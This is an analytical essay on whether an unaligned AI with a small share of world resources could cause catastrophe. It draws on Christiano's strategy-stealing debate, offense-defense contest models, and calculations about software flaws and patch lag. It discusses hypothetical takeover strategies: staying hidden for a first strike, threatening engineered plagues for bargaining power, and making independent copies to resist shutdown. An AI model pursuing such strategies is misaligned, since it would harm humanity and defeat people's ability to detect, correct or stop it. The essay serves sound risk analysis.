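# Whether an Unaligned AI with a Small Share of the World's Resources Could Cause a Global Catastrophe

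## What is claimed about an unaligned AI with a small share of the world's resources?

An unaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Many writers on the danger from such systems imagine one more powerful than humanity, or a world that has handed most of its economy to machines nobody can control. A narrower debate concerns a world where most AI systems do what people want and an unaligned one controls perhaps 1% of the money, computing power and industry. One camp thinks this is enough to cause a global catastrophe, because destroying things takes far fewer resources than protecting them. The other thinks that humans, with the remaining 99% and capable AI of their own, can contain it.

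The usual numbers come from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on a forum for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Christiano supposed that unaligned AI (the small holder) controls 1% of the world's resources and that humans, with AI systems that serve them (the aligned majority), control 99%. He asked whether humans could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving things they like. His question was about who owns what in the very long run and did not cover how many people might die along the way, which some of his critics did ask about.

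Even counting only world output, one percent of the world's resources is more than a trillion dollars a year. The AI is also assumed to be good at using those resources. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the kind of system that people in this field worry about, one that makes and carries out plans and beats the best humans at work that confers power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion.

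Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's post, said he was a little confused about how humans would come to hold 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI the rest. If people failed to solve alignment and deployed the systems anyway, he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. He thought a 99% human share made more sense in a world that had mostly solved alignment, where many AI systems improved gradually but somebody still built an unaligned one by accident or out of malice.

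### The symmetry argument

Christiano based his hope on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The argument divides the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's resources, and assumes that every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does. The world then has 100 players in the same position, so each must have the same expected share of the final total. In a unit-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to one, whatever anybody does, so each player's expected share is 1%, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%. A cleverer plan doesn't increase the AI's expected share, because all 99 groups can use an equally clever one.

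The result concerns the expected human share, so it still allows for a chance that the AI takes everything. Suppose the contest is winner-takes-all and each of the 100 players is equally likely to win. The AI then has a 1% chance of taking everything, while the expected human share is still 99%. Someone who regards a 1% chance of losing the world as an emergency can accept the whole argument and stay worried. Taylor's formal results are also narrower than the informal version. One theorem covers a very particular kind of game, and the other assumes a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies beforehand.

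The argument depends mainly on the premise that each human group is as effective as the AI. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. By "flexible" he meant that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence. They need that option because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can start planning for that today. The assumption holds most easily for money, because an aligned AI can earn it for humans exactly as an unaligned AI would earn it for itself.

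The name "strategy-stealing" misleads people because it suggests copying an opponent's moves. It comes from a game theory argument that in certain symmetric games the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. That proof doesn't involve observing or imitating an opponent. Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano in the comments, thought the word suggested literal copying and proposed "strategy matching" instead. Christiano had already written that he pictured the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival had used to find a strategy, rather than observing and copying the rival.

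Wei Dai doubted that an aligned AI could compete equally with an unaligned one, because an aligned AI defers to people, who do not always understand what a superhuman planner is doing. Christiano argued that a user who expected rivals' resources to be more useful would want the AI to do what the rivals were doing. Wei Dai answered with the example of playing chess against a much stronger machine. He could know that his opponent was building a better position and still be unable to stop it unless he let a machine of his own make every decision. Christiano had just said that he would probably not have time to engage much further, and he did not reply to the chess example in that thread.

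It is unclear which side of that exchange had the stronger argument, but it may not matter much when the human majority is this large. Suppose the AI holds 1% of resources and competes by ordinary means, and that influence is proportional to resources multiplied by effectiveness, ignoring growth. If deference made each human group only half as effective as the AI, humans would still have 49.5 units of influence to the AI's 1, or about 98% of the total. If it made them a tenth as effective, they would have about 91%.

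Christiano claimed less for the assumption than people who cite it sometimes do. He wrote that there is no clean argument for it, called it a plausible default, and spent most of the post on eleven ways it could fail. The one he thought most important is a failure to solve alignment, which the 1% case excludes by assuming that the majority has AI that works for it. Readers of the forum were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them answered a poll attached to the post on whether the assumption is close enough to true to act on. Their probabilities ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four were above 50%. The respondents chose to take part, and they were judging the assumption in general, so someone could have rejected it because human institutions drift, for example, without particularly fearing a small holder with a weapon.

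### What destruction does to the argument

This arithmetic assumes a fixed total. In a unit-sum game, one player's loss is another's gain, so the worst the AI can do to humans is take what they have. A catastrophe, however, shrinks the total. If an attack destroys half of everything, the hundred payoffs add up to one half, and the symmetry argument guarantees humans only 99% of that half.

In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the ways the assumption can fail and attributed several to this gap. In a game that is not zero-sum, a player can threaten to destroy value to gain bargaining power. Some players may want others to have less. Small groups also have less reason than large ones to contribute to public goods, among which he included not raising the probability of extinction, although they benefit as much as anyone.

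Matching the AI's strategy helps the human groups when that strategy is to earn money or build factories, but not when it is to start a pandemic. Perhaps each of the 99 human groups also has the resources to start one, so the AI has no option that the humans lack. Even then, the symmetry would not be reassuring, because a group that matched the AI would only add a second pandemic to the first and could not help the people the first had already killed.

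Christiano listed this problem under the heading of human fragility. He argued that aligned AI systems will probably want to keep humans alive, at least so that humans can say what they want. An AI that cares about paperclips doesn't need humans to survive, so it could gain an edge by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. He added that machines might instead be more vulnerable than humans, since they also rely on a lot of complicated infrastructure. He thought that storing some humans and reviving them later would be workable as a last resort, but granted that most people would be very unhappy in a world where that became necessary.

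Christiano kept a fixed total of resources as his default assumption mostly because of the scale on which he was thinking. Nearly all the resources in the universe lie around distant stars, and in Christiano's view nothing people do now has much effect on how much is out there. They can change whose preferences will govern those resources, and he added in a parenthesis "or by causing extinction". On that scale the total is close to fixed. A plague that killed a third of humanity would barely change it, provided that the survivors recovered and kept their 99%. This is a consistent way to think about the long-run future, but it means that a global catastrophe could happen even if the strategy-stealing assumption is true.

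One commenter on the post claimed that, with current technology, attack has such an advantage over defence that a rogue AI with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory. The commenter said the same of a human group that meant to destroy humanity and had a powerful AI as its tool. In this scenario, the attacker would hide from the majority and then wipe it out in a single first strike that nobody could block. The commenter compared the situation to a duel between two cowboys, in which the slower man plans to steal the faster man's strategy but is shot dead before he can draw. Another reader objected that a slower gunman does not have equal resources. The commenter replied that even if both men had the same reflexes, the one who realised second that he should shoot first would still lose.

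The commenter got two replies. The first was that the assumption requires only that, if one side has a good strategy, an equally good one exists for the other side; it does not recommend copying. The second was that Christiano's post already covers the point in its items on human fragility, recklessness and the things people care about besides influence. The commenter accepted the first reply but rejected the second, arguing that a post that opens with 1% against 99% should say immediately that the 1% could choose to eliminate the 99%, because that is the main fact.

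The reply about existence is logically correct. The majority's counterpart to a first strike is a first strike of its own, which it should win easily with 99% of the world's resources, but only if it knows there is somebody to strike. The small holder knows where the humans are, while the humans may not know that it exists. The duel is therefore a better illustration of the importance of information than of speed. A majority that knows what it faces has an equally good strategy available, but one that doesn't know may not. The commenter gave no calculation for the 0.25% figure, so it shows only how lopsided one person believes the contest to be and should not be treated as an estimate.

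### Three outcomes and three conditions

In that comment, "victory" means that the AI eliminates nearly everyone and then controls the future. Others who warn about an AI with few resources mean a billion deaths, or human extinction with no winner. People in the debate often treat these outcomes as the same, although an attacker would need very different things to achieve each one.

Mass death is the least demanding kind of catastrophe to cause. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) gives a usable threshold, which is an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting longer than a decade. At today's population, 15% is roughly 1.2 billion people. An attack that killed that many would have a far higher death toll than any event in recorded history, but about 85% of humanity would survive, probably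 still in control of most of what remained and searching for the attacker.

To cause extinction, an attacker would have to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, in submarines and in shelters. The last few survivors may be much harder to kill than the first few billion people, so evidence that a weapon could meet Bostrom's threshold is weak evidence that it could cause extinction.

To take over, by contrast, an AI with a small share of resources would have to keep itself supplied with power, chips and repairs after its attack, when the people who used to provide them were dead or hostile. Christiano's remark about machine infrastructure counts against the attacker here. A takeover might also kill hardly anyone, if the AI gained control by persuasion or purchase. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* takes the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord and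 uses it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The term therefore covers extinction and a permanent takeover, but not a billion deaths from which civilisation recovers. The wider term "global catastrophe" includes those deaths.

The claim that an AI with a small share of resources could cause any of these outcomes depends on three conditions. The AI's share must be enough to carry out some method of causing the outcome, the AI must be willing to use that method, and the majority must fail to prevent the attack or limit it in time. The chance of catastrophe is the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the other two. If each chance were 50%, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of catastrophe would be 12.5%.

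However, the three numbers are not independent. Money that the majority spends on defence raises the cost of a successful attack, so whether the AI can afford one depends on the defender as well as on technology. An AI is also less willing to attack if it expects to lose and has something to lose. A good estimate for one outcome does not carry over to the others, because an AI that wants to run the world afterwards has reason to avoid weapons that would wreck it, which leaves it fewer options than an AI that does not care whether anything survives.

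People who think the small holder is dangerous need all three conditions to hold, and they think each is likelier than it looks. They argue that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, because the attacker picks one method and one moment, while the defender has to protect people everywhere, all the time. They see no reason why an AI with no use for humans would spare them, and Christiano agreed in the comments that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage over those who want it full. They also doubt that the holders of the other 99% of the world's resources would ever act together to prevent an attack. These holders have laws and taboos, they quarrel with each other, and their AI systems may work more cautiously because people insist on checking them. Some of them are governments that would not cooperate even if they could.

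People who trust the majority need only one of the conditions for a catastrophe to fail, and they point to different ones. Some think the majority would use its far greater research capacity to make the known methods of attack unworkable. Others expect the AI to trade or live peacefully rather than fight nearly everyone. Shah expected humans to keep control of at least 99% of resources as long as they have solved alignment and are not fighting among themselves. He thought they could do better than match the AI, for instance by agreeing to shut it down. They could do that only if they had noticed it. The commenter who gave the 0.25% figure forecast a total win for the AI, but said that a very different balance between attack and defence, or the AI's failure to stay hidden, would change that forecast.

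## Why might destroying be cheaper than protecting?

People give four arguments for thinking that destroying takes fewer resources than protecting. The most general is that a power grid or a human body works only while its parts stay in one of a fairly small number of arrangements, so nearly any large change will break it and only a few changes will repair it. This is true whatever the technology, but it applies to the attacker's equipment too. Most changes to a missile make it work less well, and the AI's own data centres are as easy to break as anyone else's. The argument explains why damage is easier than repair once an attack has got through, but not how many resources it takes to get through.

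An attacker can also choose its target. If losing any one of a hundred facilities would cripple a country, the country has to guard all hundred, while an attacker has to overcome the guards at only one. This asymmetry is structural too, because it comes from what each side needs in order to succeed and would remain if both had the same weapons. But a country can reduce the number of such facilities by storing spare transformers and several months of food.

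An attacker that nobody has noticed can also choose when to strike, so it needs to be ready only once, while the defender has to be ready every day for years. How much this matters depends on how well the attacker can hide and on the kind of defence. Guards have to be paid every day, so each extra day raises the defender's costs as an extra target would, but a repaired software flaw stays repaired at almost no further cost. The economists Kovenock and Roberson (2017) argue in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* that defenders of borders, transport and computer networks can often hide their resources too, or move them at random, fast enough that an attacker cannot plan around them.

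The fourth argument, about weapons that copy themselves, depends entirely on technology. Destroying twice as many buildings takes roughly twice as many bombs, but a computer worm or a contagious disease spreads using its victims' own machines or bodies, so the attacker's costs need not grow with the number of victims. Some defences can be copied just as easily. A software fix can reach a million machines for little more than the cost of writing it, although a vaccine must still be manufactured dose by dose. The layout of a network also matters. Kovenock and Roberson describe Goyal and Vigier's model of contagious attacks, in which, for some parameter values, the best design connects everybody through one central point and puts the whole defence there.

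### Weakest-link and best-shot contests

Economists have developed the argument about targets most fully, using two terms from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). That paper was about public goods, which benefit a whole community regardless of who contributed, rather than about attacks. Under the weakest-link rule, the community's benefit depends only on the smallest contribution. If each family on an island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the flood comes over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough. The weakest-link rule applies to a defender who must hold every target, and the best-shot rule applies to an attacker who needs only one success.

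The aligned majority consists of many defenders, so Hirshleifer's original question about how much people neglect a public good also matters here. He found that they neglect it much less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, found that if people differ in how hard they find effort, a weakest-link system is only as reliable as the member who finds it hardest. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard. Varian also found that group size makes no difference if all members are alike, but governments and companies differ.

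*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a game in which an attacker and a defender each decide how much to spend at every target, and neither recovers what it spends. A side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total spending there, so an attacker who spends *a* against a defender's *d* wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). Economists call this formula the lottery contest success function. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) showed that the game has only one equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side can gain by changing its plan alone.

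In that equilibrium the attacker attacks every target with equal force. Suppose there are 100 targets, and holding them all is worth 99 times as much to the defender as breaking one is to the attacker. The defender then outspends the attacker by 99 to 1 at every target and wins each with probability 99%. It holds all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the attacker succeeds 63% of the time. The defender's total spending is also 37% of what the targets are worth to it, so on average it does no better than if it had given up. If it valued the targets any less, it would sometimes leave them all undefended. Clark and Konrad found that with enough targets the defender's payoff is zero even if defence has the advantage at each one.

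People defending their own lives would not surrender because their expected gain was zero. In the game, a defender who values the targets more spends more. A defender who valued them 10,000 times as highly as the attacker did would hold all 100 about 99% of the time, but would have to outspend the attacker by 10,000 to 1. A majority with 99% of the world's resources can outspend a small holder that uses its whole 1% by at most 99 to 1.

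Kovenock and colleagues also tested the game with 96 students at Purdue University, using four targets. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker earned 40 for breaking one. Attackers spent an average of 4.4 tokens per target, compared with 19.4 for defenders, but still won 51% of the time, close to the theoretical 52%. When the experimenters changed the rule so that the larger allocation always won the target, attackers again spent 4.4 but won only 33% of the time. Chance evidently helps the weaker side, although part of the drop came from defenders spending somewhat more under the second rule.

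Attackers in the lottery version attacked at most one target more than half the time, although in theory they should have attacked all four. Those who spread their tokens appeared to do better, earning 6.66 tokens on average against 3.83 for those who picked one target, but this comparison leaves out players who spent far too much. With everyone included, the gap almost disappears. The experiment is decent evidence that an outspent attacker can do well against ordinary people, but little evidence about an attacker outspent 99 to 1.

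### An illustration with fixed budgets

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. An attacker has 1 unit to spend, and a defender has 99, which it spreads evenly over *n* vital targets. The lottery formula gives the attacker's chance of winning each target. If the attacker puts its whole unit into one target, it faces a defence of 99/*n* and succeeds with probability *n*/(*n* + 99). If it spreads the unit evenly over all the targets, it has 1% of the spending at each and wins at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table gives its chance of winning all of them with the same even spread.

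| Vital targets | Wins the one target it attacks | Attacks all, wins at least one | Attacks all, wins all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 3% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 99 | 50% | 63% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 91% | over 99.9% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |

The attacker reaches even odds at 99 targets because the defender can then spend only one unit on each, which matches the attacker's one unit. The formula gives the same results if both budgets double, but this may not be true of real weapons.

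When there are few targets, the attacker can win only by luck. If the larger force always won, a concentrated attack would fail against 10 targets and succeed against 1,000. Anyone who uses this reasoning to claim that 1% of the world's resources is enough to cause a catastrophe therefore needs to show that the world has a great many targets, each of them vital.

Many facilities are vital enough that losing one would be terrible for a city, but probably very few are so vital that losing one would kill a billion people. Suppose the attacker needs several successes. If it spreads its unit over 99 targets, it wins at least two 26% of the time, at least three 8% of the time and at least five only 0.3% of the time.

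### When the attacker has to succeed everywhere

Extinction may require the attacker to win every target. If the targets are separate groups of people, any one of which could rebuild the population, humanity survives as long as one group does. Needing only one success, which favours the small holder in some catastrophes, therefore favours the majority when the outcome is extinction. If the attacker has a 0.01 chance against each group, its chance of defeating all *n* groups is 0.01 to the power *n*, or one in a million for three groups. If the larger force always won, the attacker would have no chance, because it could not field the larger force everywhere at once against a defender with 99 times its resources.

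*Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. People can prevent a catastrophe from starting, they can respond before it becomes global, and some may survive even if it does. If each layer independently stopped 99% of threats, one threat in a million would get through all three.

The layers are not independent, though, and neither are the groups of survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss conditions that can weaken the defence layers without themselves threatening extinction. A long war, for instance, might weaken all three. If a single fact determined whether every layer held, the chance of all three failing would be 1% rather than one in a million.

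A weapon that copies itself makes this worse. Suppose it reaches each of 1,000 groups with the attacker's full unit of force, while the defender still divides its 99 units among them. Suppose also that if the weapon beats one group's defences, it beats all the others for the same reason. The attacker's chance of winning everywhere is then 91%, the same as its chance of winning against one group. The tiny chances in the last column apply only to the extent that different people would survive for different reasons, such as distance, immunity or shelter.

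In a 2025 Scientific American article, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which does research on national security, described a team's attempt to examine specific scenarios for human extinction caused by AI. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team did come up with scenarios, so dispersal isn't an absolute protection, but it judged that each would be immensely challenging to carry out and that an AI would have to overcome major constraints.

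### Repeated attempts

An attacker that fails may try again. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, recall that after the Irish Republican Army's bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the group said she would have to be lucky every time, while it would have to be lucky only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The same calculation applies to attacking 100 targets at once.

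This number holds only if the attacker has a new unit of resources for each attempt. If it divided one unit across 100 attempts on a single target, and the target's 99 units of defence stayed in place, its total chance of success would be about 1%. It would gain nothing by waiting unless it acquired more resources in the meantime.

The calculation also assumes that nobody catches the attacker after a failure. If each failed attempt carried a 10% risk of capture, the chance of ever succeeding would be about 9%, however many attempts the attacker planned. At a 50% risk, it would be about 2%. The 1% may also reflect uncertainty about whether a method works at all. In that case, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and the attacker needs a new method. The attacker can improve its later chances by learning from failures, but the defender can learn from them too.

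### Shared defences and counterattack

The fixed-budget example favours the attacker mainly by assuming that money spent defending one target does nothing for the others. Some defences protect many targets at once, such as a software fix, a treatment that works against a whole family of diseases, or an investigation that finds the attacker. If the defender spends half its budget on a defence that counts in full at all 1,000 targets and spreads the other half among them, a concentrated attack succeeds about 2% of the time instead of 91%. The argument that an AI with a small share of resources could succeed is therefore strongest when each target needs its own defences, such as guards and walls, and could nearly disappear when one defence covers them all.

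Kovenock and Roberson show that a defender can get some of this benefit even with separate defences. In their game the larger force always wins, and the defender chooses its level of force at random but raises and lowers it at all the targets together. An attack too weak for one target is then too weak for the others, so a second simultaneous attack uses more resources without improving the odds, and in a weakest-link network the attacker strikes one target at most. If ten targets are worth 99 times as much to the defender as success is to the attacker, the attacker's average gain from an attack exactly equals the value of the resources it uses. The attacker does equally well by not attacking, and in equilibrium it doesn't attack about 90% of the time. This deterrent effect requires an attacker that has some other use for its resources.

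Real targets also differ in importance. If attacks on only 10 of the 1,000 could cause a catastrophe and the defender knows which, it can concentrate its 99 units on those, and the attacker's chance of success falls from 91% to 9%. If the defender guesses wrong, the attacker may find a vital target with no defence.

A given sum of money may buy less attack than defence. Arce and colleagues noted in 2012 that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had not yet proved cost-efficient for terrorists compared with ordinary attacks, because such weapons are hard to obtain and make their owners easier for intelligence services to detect. A very capable AI might find them easier to obtain. But a weapon that would do a lot of damage for its price if it worked may still be a poor use of money for someone who has to acquire it in secret.

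Finally, the defender in the example never attacks, and Arce and colleagues likewise left strikes against the attacker out of their model. Chowdhury (2016) points out that the rule each side faces depends on which of them is attacking. If the majority attacks the small holder, a single discovery could be enough to destroy it, provided it runs in one place or finding one part of it exposes the rest. If it has made many independent copies of itself, any one of which could start again, the majority has to find every copy.

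## Does the attacker keep its advantage as both sides grow stronger?

The lottery formula gives the attacker the same chances however rich both sides become, but many real contests don't work that way. An attacker can march around a wall that covers half a border, but a wall twice as long may stop it completely. France's Maginot Line left out the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army came through Belgium in 1940. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) thought it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. Capable AI would let both the small holder and the majority build more drones and search more software for flaws than anyone does today, so it matters which side that growth would help.

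### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe write *F*(*A*, *D*) for the success an attacker can expect if it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success can be a probability, as in the lottery formula, or an amount, such as the territory an army captures. They use this function to define two measures of how easy an attack is.

The ratio-for-success is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that reaches a chosen level of success. A larger ratio means an easier attack. For example, if a defender has spent $99 million and an attacker needs $1 million for an even chance of success, the ratio is 99.

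Success-from-a-ratio fixes the spending ratio instead. It is *F*(*D*/*R*, *D*), the attacker's expected success when the defender outspends it *R* to 1. If both sides commit everything they have, the small holder's expected success is *F*(*D*/99, *D*). But if the majority spent only 1% of its resources on defence while the small holder spent its whole share on attack, the two would spend about the same amount, and *R* would be about 1. How much of its 99 to 1 advantage the majority uses depends on how seriously people take the threat.

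Both measures can change as *D* grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it offensive-then-defensive scaling when both rise at first and fall later. They treat the advantage of striking first as a separate subject, so surprise affects the measures only if a model includes it.

### Gaps and saturation

In their model of an invasion, the defender has to hold a front made up of *N* points, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each point. Attackers get through a point only if they outnumber the defenders there by some ratio, which a military rule of thumb puts at three to one. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker sends the maximum useful number of troops to as many points as it can. They measure the attacker's success by the size of the force that gets through.

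In one of their examples, there are ten points, the required ratio is two to one, and one unit is the largest force that a point can hold. The defender spreads its army evenly across the points. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, loses twice that amount and gets 0.8 units through. With three units each, the attacker fills three points and gets 1.2 units through. With five units each, it gets nothing through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can fit only one unit there, so even a larger attacking army would fail.

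Growth on both sides helps the attacker as long as it can concentrate on places that the defender covers thinly, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. Eventually the defender covers every place well enough, which they call defensive saturation. The Allied landings in Normandy depended on such a gap. A long disinformation campaign made the German army spread its forces over many possible landing places. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, Germany could have held all of these places more comfortably.

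An attacker outnumbered 99 to 1 does much worse. On a front of ten points it never gets anyone through, whatever the size of the armies, because the defender has about ten times the attacker's whole force at each point. The attacker can get through only if the front has more than 198 points. On a front of 1,000 points, as both armies grow, the force that gets through peaks at about 1.2 units when the defender has about 300, then falls to zero once the defender has 500. So in this model, growth matters to the side with the small share only where there are very many places to attack, as in the earlier example with *n* vital targets.

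Their other model concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker has found *A* flaws and the defender has found *D*, the defender knows, on average, a share *D*/*N* of the attacker's flaws, which leaves the attacker with *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) zero-days. With ten flaws and equal effort, the expected number of zero-days rises to 2.5 when each side has found five, then falls to zero when both have found all ten.

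Garfinkel and Dafoe treated better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' effort, and so expected automation to help attackers for a while and defenders eventually. They added that the two sides' automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do, and that this overlap favours the defender. A small holder that was a copy of one of the majority's models would probably search much as those models do, while one developed separately might find flaws they miss.

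Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern, though it can also arise without them:

- An attack on a point fails if the defender covers that point fully.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where it has much better coverage than the defender.
- The attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, but something substantial if it succeeds at one.

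Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that missile defence meets the second condition. They considered a warship that fires *D* interceptors at *A* incoming missiles. If each interceptor hits with probability *P*, and each missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits on the ship is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). For a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, this number grows in proportion to the number of missiles. It would stop growing only if the ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but long before that the interceptors would interfere with one another and destroy their own side's missiles. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe called saturation by drones "plausible but far from certain". They left attacks with pathogens to future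 work.

Even if growth on both sides favours the attacker, a small attacker is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose each interceptor has a 10% chance of hitting, and a ship fires 99 of them at every missile. A missile then gets past all 99 about once in 34,000 tries. Doubling both arsenals doubles the expected number of missiles that get through, but that number is still very small. This assumes that interceptors fail independently. If one decoy fools them all, firing 99 is no better than firing one. The example also ignores cost, and an interceptor may cost more than the missile it is meant to stop.

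### A search for 1,000 flaws

The small holder does better when it searches for flaws in software. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds them independently, with diminishing returns, so that a defender who invests *D* finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*D*). The attacker searches with a hundredth of that effort, a round number close to 1 in 99. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is then

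1000 × e^(−*D*) × (1 − e^(−*D*/100)).

The table gives this number for four levels of effort. Its last two columns show how many flaws the attacker has found and could still use if the defender had left 1% or 10% of its own discoveries unrepaired. The figures are illustrative.

| Defender's effort *D* | Flaws the defender has found | Known only to the attacker | Usable if 1% stay unrepaired | Usable if 10% stay unrepaired |
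|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 632 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 993 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | nearly all | 0.004 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

If the defender repairs everything it finds, the attacker does best at about *D* = 1, where it can expect 3.7 private flaws, and has almost no chance of one by *D* = 10. An attacker with effort equal to the defender's could reach 250. The weaker attacker can still expect at least one whenever the defender has found between about 11% and 97% of the flaws, so a defender with a hundred times the effort has to be very thorough before its advantage is decisive. If both sides searched 10,000 such programs as hard as this one, the attacker could expect 43 private flaws in total even at *D* = 10. Most flaws allow little damage, though, and having one is a long way from causing a catastrophe.

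The calculation treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender knows about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) disputes this for power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, where software can stay unrepaired for years or even decades, a delay the paper calls patch lag. Some systems have to run continuously and can't stop for repairs. Some run software whose developer has gone out of business, and others need an old version to work with the equipment around them. The paper contrasts these systems with the Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates and can be much more resilient.

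Patch lag can remove the defender's eventual advantage. If 10% of the flaws the defender finds stay open, the number of flaws the attacker can use keeps rising with effort, from 4.3 at *D* = 1 to 9.5 at *D* = 10, because the attacker keeps finding more of them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defender knows about every point on the front but has not covered them all. The table may understate the problem. If the defender announces the flaws it finds so that users know to install the repairs, the attacker learns of the unrepaired ones without searching, and at *D* = 5 there would be 99 of them.

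When repair is the bottleneck, the remedy is to spend less on finding flaws and more on repairing them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue with limited capacity, in which overloaded staff also become worse at judging what to repair first. In that model, faster discovery is not enough to protect the system, and resilience depends on fast repair, good priorities and fewer connections through which an intrusion can spread. Discovery can also be the bottleneck. In a numerical example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up attack and defence equally, but patching becomes so fast that discovery limits the defender, and the total number of successful exploits goes from finite to unbounded. Both results come from models rather than measurements of real networks, but they show how an equal boost to attack and defence can leave the defender worse off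 if one stage of its work can't keep up.

Defenders may also be slower to use the AI they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, so they are hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential, while attackers face no such constraint. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes a case in which AI makes attackers four times as fast but defenders no faster, and the number of exposed weaknesses rises substantially. A power company may be in this position even if the majority has the better AI, because the company doesn't yet trust it with the grid.

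### The advantage of the bigger investor

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to expect the majority to stay ahead. Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper over time. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. This lets small investors train models that only large investors could afford before, but it also lets large investors train better ones. Large investors therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and they can use their lead to, for example, find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

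This argument applies to individual investors, but the majority is made up of many investors. If 99 companies and governments each held 1% of the world's computing power, they would have to pool it to train a larger model than the small holder could. The small holder might not need to train a model at all. Pilz and colleagues point out that some developers release their models' parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that thieves may steal others.

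A large investor's lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains little by improving on this, and poorer ones catch up. If the search for software flaws has such a ceiling, the majority's models will eventually be no better at it than the small holder's. The majority could still run far more copies, which Pilz and colleagues count as an advantage in defence. The calculation with 1,000 flaws already assumes that this is the majority's only advantage.

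In fields that favour attack, having the better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat less capable model. The majority's lead gives it more time to prepare, but this helps only if a workable defence exists.

In *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, Van Merwijk argued that the majority could not rely on weaker AI, because an AI defending humanity indefinitely against unaligned systems would need broadly all their capabilities. It may need them at a higher or lower level, and may also need others. For example, a bodyguard and an assassin both have to know how to shoot, and people who protect computers have to understand how others break into them. Attacker and defender need the same knowledge of the system they are fighting over,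 and both have to look for its weaknesses. Van Merwijk admitted that the thesis was not well argued and perhaps too strong.

Van Merwijk's main exception is that a defender can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks without finding any of them. Formal verification, for instance, proves mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, and it takes very different skills from hacking. In the calculation above, a proof that excluded 99% of the flaws would divide every expected number of usable flaws by 100. Patch lag would not affect the excluded flaws because there would be nothing to repair.

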